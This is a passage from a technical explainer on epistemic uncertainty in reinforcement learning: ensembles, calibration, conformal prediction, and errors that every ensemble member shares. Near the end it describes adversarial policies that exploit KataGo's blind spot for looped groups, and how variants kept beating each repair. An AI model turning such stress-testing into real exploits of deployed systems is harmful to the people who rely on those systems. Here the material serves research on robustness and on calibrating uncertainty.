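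The agent still needs the local variance. If it keeps a table of states, the local variance is at most a constant divided by the number of visits. For a neural network, O'Donoghue and colleagues take the features φ from its last layer and compute φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ, where the rows of Φ are the features from past visits. This number is large when φ points in a direction that past visits hardly covered. The calculation treats the features as given, so it misses uncertainty about the features themselves, as does an epinet that uses only the last layer.

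Earlier methods often added up standard deviations along the path instead of variances. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that leads to one uncertain reward with an action that leads to a chain of ten rewards, each with a tenth of the variance. The two actions are equally uncertain, but adding the ten standard deviations makes the chain look √10 (about 3.2) times as uncertain as it is. An agent that uses this sum as its exploration bonus has to try the chain ten times as often as the other action before the two bonuses match.

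Using the equation for exploration in DQN improved scores in 51 of 57 Atari games. The best version raised the median score from 79% to 126% of a human expert's. The 2017 paper presents the Atari agent as a heuristic because the games violate assumptions of its proofs, such as a fixed policy and an agent that never returns to the same state within an episode.

### From an upper bound to the exact variance

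Even under those assumptions, the solution U is only an upper bound on the variance of the value. For example, a lift takes the robot to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal, known probability. The robot has visited neither floor. Each is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, independently of the other, so each has a variance of 25. Without discounting, the value of entering the lift is the average of the two floors' values, which is 0, 5 or 10 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Its variance is only 12.5 because a high value on one floor can offset a low value on the other. The uncertainty Bellman equation averages the two variances instead, which gives 25.

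Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, found the local term that makes the equation exact. Write V_M(s′) for the value of the next state in plausible environment M, and V̄(s′) for its average over all plausible environments. The local term, which enters the equation with a factor of γ², is:

u(s) = Var[ V̄(s′) ] − E_M[ Var( V_M(s′) ) ]

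Both variances are over the next state. The first uses the agent's mean transition probabilities. For the second, the agent calculates the variance of the value across possible next states in each plausible environment, then averages these variances. In the lift, both floors have a mean value of 5, so the first term is 0. In half of the plausible environments the floors have equal value, with a variance of 0, and in the other half they are worth 0 and 10, with a variance of 25. The second term is therefore 12.5 and u is −12.5. Adding the 25 from the next states gives 12.5, which is correct.

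The local uncertainty can be negative because it corrects for errors that cancel. This happens in the paper's small example, which has four plausible environments. The earlier equation gives a variance of 21.3 there, about 36% above the true value of 15.7. If both the environment and the policy are deterministic, each state has only one successor, so no errors can cancel and the upper bound is exact.

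The proof assumes that the agent never revisits a state in an episode, which a designer can ensure in tasks of limited length by including the step number in the state. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs about different state-action pairs are independent. This assumption is reasonable for a table, but not for a neural network, which uses the same weights for every door.

On small grids, agents that explored with the exact equation lost less reward while learning than agents that used the upper bound or the plain ensemble variance. In larger problems, Luis and colleagues had to give up the exact equation. They trained an ensemble of models, each with its own value network, and tried to estimate the positive part of the local term. Its average was often around 0.001, even where the value networks disagreed strongly, which was too small for another network to learn from. They replaced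 it with the variance of the value ensemble at the current state. That variance already includes uncertainty about later states, so adding it up along the path counts the same uncertainty more than once and again gives an upper bound.

### Why each member needs its own target

An ensemble can pass uncertainty back to earlier states without a variance equation if each member learns only from its own estimate of the next state's value. Suppose two members value the next state at 0 and 10, there is no reward, and the discount is 0.9. Their separate targets are 0 and 9, so they also disagree about the earlier state. If both instead train towards the discounted average of their estimates, each has a target of 4.5. Their disagreement about the earlier state then disappears, even though neither member has learned anything about the next state.

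Many agents nevertheless gave all members a shared target. They used a low one, such as the average minus the standard deviation or the smallest of the members' estimates, to avoid overrating actions that the data didn't cover. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that losing the spread between members can have the opposite of the intended effect, even when the shared target is itself cautious.

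Ghasemipour and colleagues analysed ensembles of very wide networks, for which the result of training has a formula. When each member has its own targets, its deviation from the average is carried back through the updates, and the agent takes the standard deviation at the end. A standard deviation can't be negative, so subtracting it never raises the estimate. When the members share targets, the agent takes the standard deviations first and then carries them back through the updates, using weights that depend on how the network generalizes between states. Some of these weights can be negative. If two states have standard deviations of 2 and 3 and reach a third with weights of 1 and −1, the penalty at the third is 2 − 3 = −1, and subtracting it raises the estimate. Ghasemipour and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of small random problems and set aside those in which training would diverge.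 In 221 simulations, shared targets turned the penalty into a bonus for at least one state-action pair.

As in the linear Gaussian case, rewards appear in the formula for the average but not in the formula for the spread, which they can influence only indirectly, through the policy. In *MINT*, by contrast, a stairwell worth −6 gives the door a higher variance than a cupboard worth 4 would. In a wide network, the spread at the door depends on the training data and on how similar the network treats the door and other inputs as being, so it can't reflect how bad an unseen stairwell would be.

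The practical tests were in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed data set and can't try actions itself. In the hardest tests, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze by combining parts of recorded runs. With 64 separate networks, the method scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two tasks in the largest maze, which were leading results in 2022. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 39.6 and 47.5. Versions with shared targets failed entirely on the maze tasks, though their code differed by only two lines.

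Training 64 independent networks ran at about a ninth of the speed of training one. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of ensemble that need less computation, including several heads on a shared body, the design used in bootstrapped DQN. In the mazes, all three failed at most settings. An ensemble with enough variety for exploring Atari games may not have enough for caution when the agent can't correct its mistakes by trying things out.

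### Three failures in large networks, and their repairs

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, September 2026) examines why these methods still worked only in some environments. It identifies three separate problems and combines fixes for them in an agent called DEVOTE.

The first problem is that the spread can vanish in gaps between the data. In one experiment with networks trained on three clusters of points along a curve, both a bootstrapped ensemble and an ensemble with ordinary random priors became confident between the clusters, where their predictions were wrong. The random priors were almost straight lines over the whole range, and a trainable network that cancels a straight line at the clusters tends to cancel it in between as well.

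Each prior in DEVOTE is a sum of many cosine waves with random frequencies, and a setting called the length scale determines how quickly the prior varies across inputs. With a short length scale, the prior's values at the clusters provide little information about its values in the gaps, so the trainable network can't cancel the prior there.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues then tested the priors on eight standard data sets for predicting a number. They sorted each data set by one input, held out the middle third as unfamiliar, and trained on most of the rest. The detection score is the probability that the spread is higher at a random unfamiliar input than at a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. It counts only unfamiliar inputs where the prediction error was larger than at 90% of the familiar inputs. The correlation column shows how closely the spread followed the size of the error over all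 test inputs, and the last column shows the same correlation for an artificial curve.

| Source of the disagreement | Detection score | Correlation with error | Correlation, artificial curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.410 |
| Ordinary random priors | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.596 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.681 |

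The cosine priors were clearly the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but on the real data the plain bootstrapped ensemble's uncertainty tracked the error most closely. On the Power data set, the cosine priors with the shorter length scale had a detection score of 0.907 but a correlation with error of only 0.015, which is practically none. This is probably because the networks with priors learned to cancel them in this test without using the correct answers, so their spread could reflect only where the data were, while the members of the bootstrapped ensemble had to fit the answers. The correlations for the real data are approximate because the true function is unknown, and a network trained on the full data set was used in its place.

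These figures come from ordinary prediction, where the correct answers stay fixed. Values are harder, because the targets contain the agent's own estimates, and here the second problem appears. When the agent trains f + g by temporal-difference learning, where g is the fixed prior, the trainable part f learns as if the reward were

r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

Suppose a step earns no reward, and the prior is −2 before it and 4 after it. With a discount of 0.9, f learns from a reward of 0 + 3.6 + 2 = 5.6. Over a whole path the added terms cancel, except for the prior at the starting point, which f has to cancel anyway, so they would not affect a perfect learner's result. But a real network has to fit large random rewards unrelated to the task, and it passes its errors back to earlier states.

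DEVOTE uses separate networks to estimate the average value and the spread around it. One network learns the average value from the real rewards. A second, the corrector, learns to cancel the prior in visited states, so the prior and the corrector sum to nearly zero there but leave a large residual elsewhere. A third learns the discounted total of these residuals along the path ahead. The spread is computed from the residuals and their discounted total, so it depends on how unfamiliar the current state is and how soon the agent will reach other unfamiliar states. This has the structure of the uncertainty Bellman equation but doesn't require a model.

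To test the separation, the researchers froze a half-trained policy in two simulated control tasks and had agents learn its values. They compared the predictions with average returns from 16 runs per test situation. In the first task, balancing a pole on a cart, separate learning flagged unfamiliar states better than standard learning, and its spread matched the value errors more closely. Standard learning's spread was nearly the same everywhere. In the second task, controlling a running robot, separate learning was better on both measures only with length scales of 2.5 or more. With either method, some value predictions in unfamiliar states were still badly wrong.

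Only the first network receives rewards, and it contributes nothing to DEVOTE's spread. An unfamiliar stairwell and an unfamiliar broom cupboard therefore get about the same spread if they are equally far from the training data, whether or not they matter to the task. This means the spread largely lacks the main advantage of value variance, which is that it ignores gaps in knowledge that are irrelevant to the task.

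For exploration, Diaz-Bone and colleagues had the third network add up the absolute sizes of the leftovers, so that positive and negative ones couldn't cancel. This improved exploration. But adding sizes along a path is like adding standard deviations, which O'Donoghue and colleagues had shown exaggerates the uncertainty of long chains. The total is a useful measure of how much novelty the agent can reach, but it doesn't estimate how far off a value might be.

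The third problem is that the networks stop adapting. Exploration removes the novelty that the agent was pursuing, so its objective keeps changing. After long training on a changing objective, many neurons in a network become almost inactive and the network learns less from new data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. DEVOTE periodically mixes the weights of the third network and of the exploring policy with fresh random ones, but does not reset the network for average value. In one run without these resets, an agent in a U-shaped maze stayed in the part it knew, while an agent with resets moved on into the unexplored arm. Inactive neurons only partly explain the problem, because a moderate reset strength removed nearly all of them and the agent still explored too little.

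In tests without reward, DEVOTE with all three repairs explored more of a spiral maze and more of the running robot's range of movement than four other methods. It matched the best of them on a 50-by-50 version of the descending grid. An ensemble with ordinary random priors did well in the spiral maze but gained little elsewhere, even on the grid. The 2018 experiments on the grid had gone well, but they included a reward to find and used a different base agent. DEVOTE also earned the most in two tasks that combined a misleading reward with a distant goal. In one, a four-legged robot earned rewards for moving straight towards its target, but a wall blocked the way.

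The researchers tried four length scales in each environment and kept the one that produced the best exploration. This was the shortest for the spiral maze and the longest for the running robot. A delivery robot can't run this comparison for a door it has never opened, so the size of its spread there would depend partly on a length scale that somebody had tuned elsewhere.

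## Ranking errors correctly and sizing them correctly

A spread of the wrong size can still be useful. A robot with time to inspect only one of ten unfamiliar doors can pick the one it is most uncertain about as long as its uncertainty estimates rank the doors correctly. A robot that calls the porter whenever its value estimate could be off by more than 3 points needs calibrated uncertainty estimates, meaning ones of the right size. Uncertainty estimates can have either property without the other.

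### Measuring ranking and calibration

Researchers usually measure ranking with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the test cases by stated uncertainty with their order by actual error. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. When each case is either a success or a failure, researchers often use a detection score like the one Diaz-Bone and colleagues used for unfamiliar inputs. In this case, the score is the probability that a random failure had a higher stated uncertainty than a random success. Multiplying every stated uncertainty by the same positive number changes neither measure.

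Calibration depends on whether the stated spreads are the right size. One measure, coverage, is the share of cases in which the truth falls within the stated range. If the errors are Gaussian and the spreads are right, 68% of errors are smaller than one spread (one-sigma coverage) and 95% are smaller than two. Another measure is the average absolute error divided by the average spread, which is about 0.80 for calibrated Gaussian errors.

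Suppose a robot's value estimates for three doors are off by 1, 4 and 10. If it reports standard deviations of 0.1, 0.4 and 1, it ranks the errors perfectly, but each error is ten times the reported standard deviation. If it reports 5 for every door, it doesn't rank the errors, but two of the three fall within one standard deviation, close to the 68% expected for normally distributed errors.

*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) showed that even random spreads can pass a coverage test. In its example, the stated ranges have random widths unrelated to the errors, yet coverage is exactly right at every level. The test averages over all cases, so ranges that are too wide make up for ranges that are too narrow. Levi and colleagues proposed grouping cases by stated spread and checking each group's root-mean-square error, which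 should be about 2 where the spread is about 2. A constant spread can pass this test, so they also report how much the spreads vary.

Papers don't always distinguish ranking from calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports, under the heading of calibration, a rank correlation of 0.71 between a robot's uncertainty on each task and its failure rate. The uncertainty ranks the tasks well, but the correlation doesn't show whether any stated range is wide enough.

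### A robot's model with the right ranking and the wrong scale

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested both properties on RWM-U, a released model of a four-legged robot. RWM-U is the follow-up to a learned simulator called the Robotic World Model, and it has an ensemble of five predictors. Each member predicts the next state of the robot's body fifty times a second, using 45 numbers such as joint velocities. When a policy trains inside the simulator, RWM-U subtracts the members' disagreement from the reward to keep the policy away from situations the model predicts badly.

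The test used twenty non-overlapping stretches of recorded walking. The model received the true states for 32 steps and then continued from its own predictions. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, or two seconds, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Part of this correlation arises because errors grow as a forecast goes on, so a step counter would also rank them. But disagreement ranked errors better than the counter at every horizon from eight steps up.

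The spread was far too small. At 100 steps, one-sigma coverage was 4.6% when it should have been 68%. Even one step ahead, before any errors could build up, it was 16%. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps.

One cause is how the released code makes long forecasts. At each step it averages the five members' predictions and feeds the average to every member as the next input. Suppose one member predicts a drift of 1 cm to the left per step and another predicts 1 cm to the right. With averaging, both start every step from the same point, so they are never more than 2 cm apart. If each continued from its own predictions, they would be 2 metres apart after 100 steps. When Singh ran the members separately, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

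Another cause is that the five members are small heads on a shared body, or trunk, as in bootstrapped DQN. About 89% of each member's parameters are identical to every other member's, and the heads can't disagree about anything the trunk leaves out. Singh also trained ensembles with and without a shared trunk:

| Ensemble | Squared error relative to squared spread, one step | One-sigma coverage at 100 steps, members run separately |
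|---|---|---|
| Released model, shared trunk | 174 | 33% |
| Singh's models, shared trunk | 7.6 | 46% |
| Singh's models, five separate networks | 2.6 | 60% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 1 | 68% |

The two middle rows come from only four stretches of walking. In a larger comparison on twenty stretches, separate networks improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 1.8. They also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. Separate networks still fell short at one step, probably in part because members with the same design can all be wrong in the same way.

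Each member also outputs a standard deviation σ for the randomness of the next state. This σ was 1,827 times smaller than the error. RWM-U's paper attributed the low value to little randomness in the environment, but Singh found a different explanation in the code. Training penalizes the squared error of a random sample from the predicted distribution, which on average is (μ − y)² + σ², where μ is the predicted mean and y the true value. Whatever μ is, this is lowest at σ = 0. The reward penalty ignores σ, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

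Rescaling partly fixed the problem. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon on nine recorded episodes and applied it to the tenth. This brought one-sigma coverage close to 68% at every horizon, but two-sigma coverage at 100 steps was only 84%, because very large errors were more common than in a Gaussian. On episodes that Singh's own models had never seen, the multipliers were right on average, with pooled coverage of 67% at 100 steps. But they were often wrong for a particular stretch of walking, and only 72 of 180 separate checks came out calibrated.

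All of this evidence comes from one robot with one gait on flat ground. The ensemble predicts motion, not value, and Singh trained no policy, so the test doesn't show how much the wrong scale would hurt a policy's performance. The released model may also have trained on the test episodes, since no file records its training data. Earlier work also separated ranking from scale, though. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several uncertainty penalties with a model's true prediction errors and found that the penalties differed in both their correlation with those errors and their scale.

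### What a wrong scale costs

Suppose the robot values a door at 6 with a stated spread of 1, but its errors actually have a spread of 5. A cautious planner compares actions by the estimate minus two spreads. With the stated spread, the door's lower bound is 6 − 2 = 4, so the robot prefers it to a corridor that is certain to be worth 3. With the actual spread, the bound is 6 − 10 = −4, and the robot should take the corridor. If the errors are Gaussian, the door is worth less than 4 about 34% of the time, whereas the stated spread implies about 2%. A robot that calls the porter only when its stated spread exceeds 2 also wouldn't call about this door, even though the actual spread is above that threshold.

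If every spread is too small by a factor of 5, the error is easy to fix. The planner subtracts ten spreads instead of two, and the threshold for calling drops from 2 to 0.4. A designer can find these settings by trial and error without working out the factor.

No single threshold on the spread works if the factor varies. Singh's factors are 6.6 at one step and 42 at 368 steps. If the robot should call once its errors are on the scale of 1, the threshold should be about 0.15 for one-step forecasts and 0.024 for the longest ones. Using 0.15 everywhere would make the robot tolerate long-range errors on a scale of more than 6, while using 0.024 everywhere would make it call about one-step errors of 0.16.

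A planner knows how many steps ahead it is looking, so it can use a different multiplier for each horizon. It doesn't know how far off its spread is in a new kind of place. For example, if it states a spread of 2 in a crowded lobby and 1 at a new door, the lobby looks riskier. But if the lobby's spread is right and the door's is five times too small, the error scale is 2 in the lobby and 5 at the door, so the ranking is wrong as well as the size.

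*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested fixed multipliers on agents that learned simulated walking and hopping from recorded data. An agent that subtracted one spread from its value estimates scored 77.4 on a walking task and 13.7 on a hopping task. With no subtraction, the scores were 82.5 and 58.1. The same penalty can therefore be nearly harmless in one task and ruinous in another. Upadhyay concludes that the multiplier has to suit the task, but these two settings don't show that the tasks need different multipliers, since subtracting nothing was better on both. The scores come from single training runs, and the agent had a second source of caution that stayed on throughout.

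### Why values are harder to check

Singh's robot can check a one-step prediction after a fiftieth of a second. It can't check a value this way, because a value is an average over many possible futures and the robot experiences only one of them. At the coin-toss door, a well-trained ensemble agrees on the correct value of 5, but each return is 0 or 10. Comparing the ensemble's spread with single returns would make it look badly overconfident, even though its estimate is exactly right. Averaging 100 runs from the same state reduces the standard error of the measured value to 0.5, but only a simulator can be restarted from the same state 100 times.

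Returns also take a long time to arrive. With a discount rate of 0.99, about 74% of the value of a steady reward lies more than 30 steps ahead. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) notes that uncertainty about a value depends on all the future paths the policy may take, which makes it harder to estimate than uncertainty about one step. When the policy improves, those paths change, and returns collected under the old policy don't measure the new policy's value. Held-out data don't help much with new situations, because they come from the places the agent already visits.

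*Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared learned return distributions with actual returns for a simulated running robot. Ranges meant to contain 80% of returns contained between 0 and 5% of them. After the researchers removed the average error, the same ranges contained 92 to 97%, so they had been wide enough but in the wrong place. The agents trained toward the lower of two value estimates, which biased their predictions, and widening the ranges would not correct that bias. An ensemble has the same weakness, since a bias that all its members share doesn't appear in their spread.

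Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, found a case where the ranking itself failed. Agents learned a return distribution for each action in small versions of Atari games. Prasad looked for states where these distributions implied that a cautious player might choose differently from one who cared only about the average return, then ran the game 2,000 times from each such state for each of the two best actions. Of the strongest such predictions, 40 to 95% were false, depending on the game and the type of agent. For the main type of agent, the correlation between predicted and actual differences in risk was close to zero in all three games.

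The test could detect real risk. In a simple corridor where the agent chose between a sure reward and a gamble with the same average, it confirmed the risk in 97% of the states examined, with a correlation of 0.92. An earlier version of the test wrongly made all the risk seem imaginary, because copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every restart replayed the same future. Prasad's results concern return variance, not the spread of an ensemble's values. They also show a limit of recalibration, which did not help because the learned distributions contained no usable information about the true risk.

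Another approach checks the values themselves without waiting for full returns. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) groups states by predicted value. In the group valued at 5, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state should average 5. This test is weak because errors within a group can cancel out. If two equally common doors are both valued at 5, and one gives a reward of 0 and the other 10 before the run ends, the group passes. No correction based only on the predicted value can give the two doors different values. On a simulated hopping task, such a correction reduced the calibration error by 21 to 23%, but the squared error against the one-step targets barely changed.

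Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, predicted whether a robot would complete its task. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is the probability of success, so they trained the predictor by temporal-difference learning. They evaluated it with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The Brier score combines calibration error with how well the predictions separate successes from failures. A predictor that always outputs the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but can't separate the two.

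Performance usually fell on tasks missing from the predictor's training data. For a real robot arm, one version's Brier score rose from 0.150 to 0.215, and its detection score fell from 0.80 to 0.68. The lower detection score means the ranking got worse. The Brier score combines ranking and calibration, so we can't tell from it how much the calibration worsened.

### Recalibration and the conformal guarantee

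Recalibration adjusts a finished predictor using held-out data. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) describes a method that measures how often the truth falls below each predicted percentile, then fits a curve to correct the percentiles. If the truth falls below the predicted 90th percentile only 70% of the time, the curve relabels that point as the 70th percentile. This works with enough independent data from the same source as the new cases. Levi and colleagues found that multiplying all the predicted spreads by one constant did about as well on their image data.

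Conformal prediction adds a guarantee that holds even with little data and a bad model. Suppose the robot has nine past cases whose true answers it later learned. For each, it divides the error by the stated spread, and the largest result is 5. For a new case with an estimate of 6 and a spread of 1, it gives the range 6 ± 5. If the ten cases are exchangeable (every order is equally likely), the chance that the new case has the largest ratio is one in ten. The range therefore contains the truth with at least 90% probability.

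That 90% is an average over cases. If nine in ten of the robot's decisions are about familiar corridors, its ranges can always hold in the corridors, always fail at new doors, and still satisfy the guarantee. UNIQ rescales its ensemble's spread with a conformal calculation, but it computes only one factor for the whole task, from one-step errors. Upadhyay states that this factor does not provide a guarantee for each state, and that the coverage guarantee holds when the agent computes the factor, not throughout later training.

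Exchangeability can fail in several ways when an agent learns and acts. Steps within an episode resemble one another, so Singh counts each whole episode as one case. Changing the policy also changes which situations arise. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next, and adds a margin for the change. The environment can also drift. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives recent data more weight and shows that the loss of coverage stays small if the drift is slow. After a sudden change, the loss is small only once plenty of new data has arrived.

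An agent that avoids doors with wide ranges never learns whether those ranges were right. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) notes that methods which keep adjusting to recent errors don't detect the resulting bias, because they receive only the errors that the agent's choices reveal.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent choosing the boldest policy that still looks safe will tend to choose one whose risk it has underestimated. If ten policies all have a true risk of 10%, the one that looks safest may have an estimated risk of 5%. The paper's method starts from a policy already known to be safe and uses that policy's data to limit how much more likely the new policy can make any action. The agent can calculate this increase because it knows both policies' action probabilities. The method's safety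 guarantee assumes that the environment doesn't change. The limit also rules out any action that the safe policy would never take.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends the conformal approach to returns with no final step. Nobody can observe such a return in full, so the method adds up the rewards from the first k steps and uses a sample from the agent's learned return distribution for the rest. This means the agent partly checks its predictions against themselves. The theorem subtracts a term for this from the guaranteed coverage, and the term shrinks as k grows. Another term accounts for errors in reweighting the data to match the new situations. In small simulations, the method's ranges contained close to the intended 90% of returns, while ranges taken directly from the learned distributions contained fewer.

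When the data come from a different policy, the theorem also requires that this policy took every action in every state with at least some minimum probability. A robot that has always taken the corridor doesn't meet this condition at the new door.

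## Ignorance that the estimates do not show

Recalibration can correct a spread that is five times too small by multiplying it, but a spread of zero stays at zero. Suppose there is a stairwell behind the robot's new door, and all five value networks still rate the door at about 12. The robot then goes through without calling the porter. Relying on value uncertainty means treating low uncertainty as evidence that the agent isn't missing anything important, which is justified only if such situations are rare.

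### Errors that all members share

Say the five estimates are 11, 12, 12, 12 and 13, and the true value is −6. The average estimate is 12, so the members share an error of 18, and each may also deviate a little from the average. Across the ensemble:

average squared error = (shared error)² + spread²

The five networks have a mean squared error of 324.4, of which 324 is the square of their shared error of 18 and 0.4 is the variance among their estimates. The spread reflects only the variance. Nobody can compute the shared error without knowing the true value, and training 500 networks instead of five would probably leave it near 18.

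Ensemble members can share errors because they learn from the same trips, none of which went through the new door. They also receive the same inputs, so anything the camera misses is missing for all of them. They usually have the same architecture and training rule, which tend to favour the same simple explanation when the data allow several. Agreement therefore shows that training reliably leads to one answer, which may be wrong.

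Agreement among the estimates is still some evidence that they are accurate. At a door the robot has used a thousand times, the data make a large shared error unlikely unless the building has changed, so a spread near zero is usually justified. But a spread near zero at the new door looks the same in the log. How much this matters depends on how often a capable agent's estimates share errors in situations where mistakes have serious consequences.

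### A coin in the wrong place

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent asks for help when it meets something it has misunderstood. The agent played CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, in which it earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, but the agent ignored coins along the way and continued to the far wall.

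A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor. At each time step, the first agent either acted by itself or asked the mentor, in which case it took the mentor's action. Trinh and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 levels. Five of the methods used the agent's own action probabilities to decide when it should ask. One, for example, had the agent ask when its most likely action had too low a probability, and another when the probabilities were too evenly spread (high entropy). The researchers set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour on the training levels. They did not penalize requests, and instead compared methods at equal rates of asking.

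All five triggers did better than never asking, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent made most of its requests at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the main difference from training. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five triggers. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many came early, when the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin.

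To find out whether a better trigger was possible, the researchers trained two comparison policies on the test levels. At every step, each policy only had to choose between the agent's action and the mentor's. This method isn't practical because it requires access to the unfamiliar situations in advance.

| What the comparison policy received | Asked with the coin present | Asked with the coin absent |
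|---|---|---|
| The screen image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The first agent's internal features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The policy that received the image asked for help consistently when a coin appeared in the middle of a level. The policy that received the agent's features asked mostly near ledges. Many coins in these levels lay on ledges, so getting help with the jump was a good strategy even without detecting coins. Both policies did far better than every other method, including asking at random.

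Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's features don't represent the coin. That is plausible, since the agent can succeed in every training level by running right, without locating the coin, but the evidence is indirect. Even if the features contain a faint trace of the coin, training does little to make a policy use it when the policy already scores well by asking at ledges. Training a simple classifier to find the coin from the features would be a more direct test.

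The experiment tested action probabilities and internal features, but not value variance. Action probabilities are a poor measure of missing knowledge. A robot that knows two corridors are equally good may choose between them at even odds, which gives the highest possible entropy, while a robot that is wrongly sure about a door has action probabilities with almost no entropy. An ensemble of value networks might therefore have done better than the five triggers.

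How far the lesson applies depends on what makes the ensemble's estimates disagree. It applies in full to several value heads on one trained body, or to an epinet that uses only the last layer's features, because neither can produce different estimates based on a coin that the features leave out.

Separate networks each learn their own features, so some of them might still represent the coin. But in the training levels, "the coin is worth 10" and "the right-hand end is worth 10" predict the same rewards, so the networks disagree about a misplaced coin only if their random starting weights lead some to one rule and some to the other. If training strongly favours the right-hand end, they all learn that rule. Fixed random priors that take the raw image as input have a better chance of responding to a misplaced coin, because they don't depend on which features training preserved. But the coin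 covers few pixels, and a random function of the whole screen may hardly change when the coin moves. CoinRun is therefore strong evidence against alarms built on a trained agent's own features and weaker evidence against ensembles of fully separate networks.

### A win rate of 99%

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found a class of Go positions in which KataGo's value estimate is badly wrong. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began studying this weakness. Its network estimates the probability of winning from any position, which is the position's value if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A tree search then refines this estimate.

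In Go, a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it has liberties, which are empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe from capture. KataGo misjudges large groups that form a loop. In the games it lost this way, its network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often one move before the opponent captured the loop. The opponent was weak enough in general that human amateurs could beat it.

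An estimated win rate of 99% leaves little room for value uncertainty. KataGo reports a single estimate rather than a spread, but if an ensemble's estimates all lay between 0 and 1 and averaged 0.99, their variance would be at most 0.99 × 0.01, so their standard deviation would be below 0.1.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested a cause in a post that luigi quoted in *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum thread. The network may have learned to judge whether a group is safe by something like walking along its stones from any starting point and counting eyes and liberties until the group ends in every direction. If the stones form a loop, the walk never ends and counts the same liberties repeatedly, so the group seems much safer than it is. Wu presents this as an oversimplification, but such a rule would work on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training puts little pressure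 on the network to learn a better one.

Wu had also tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which other teams had trained independently, and both had a lot of trouble with looped groups. This supports the shared-error argument more directly than CoinRun does, because the programs differed in more than their starting weights. But their errors didn't match exactly. The opponent developed against KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without adaptation, though it was at a disadvantage because it chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies. If the three programs had been used as an ensemble, they might have disagreed about some looped positions and agreed on a wrong estimate for others.

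Very deep search did not remove the error either. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Its model of the game is perfect because the rules are built in, but the search scores the ends of its branches with the same network. Unless a branch gets close to the capture, the search mostly combines wrong numbers. For the same reason, the network's direct estimate could closely match estimates from simulated moves until late in the game.

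### Attempts to repair the blind spot

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that started from looped positions, though these made up only 0.08% of its practice games. By May 2023, the retrained network won all 50 games against the original opponent, even when it searched just 32 positions per move. The researchers then adapted the opponent, and it started winning again with a slightly different loop.

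In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. They examined later versions of KataGo that had trained on more looped positions. They put another version through nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. They also trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different network architecture, because the programs with this weakness had probably all used convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods.

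| Program | Positions searched per move | Games lost to an opponent using loops | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, after practice on loops | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, after more practice | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
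| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The opponents differed between rows, so comparing the percentages doesn't show which repair worked better. Each repaired version of the network defended well against the attacks it had trained on but lost to a variation of them. People see these variations as minor and find them no harder to defend against.

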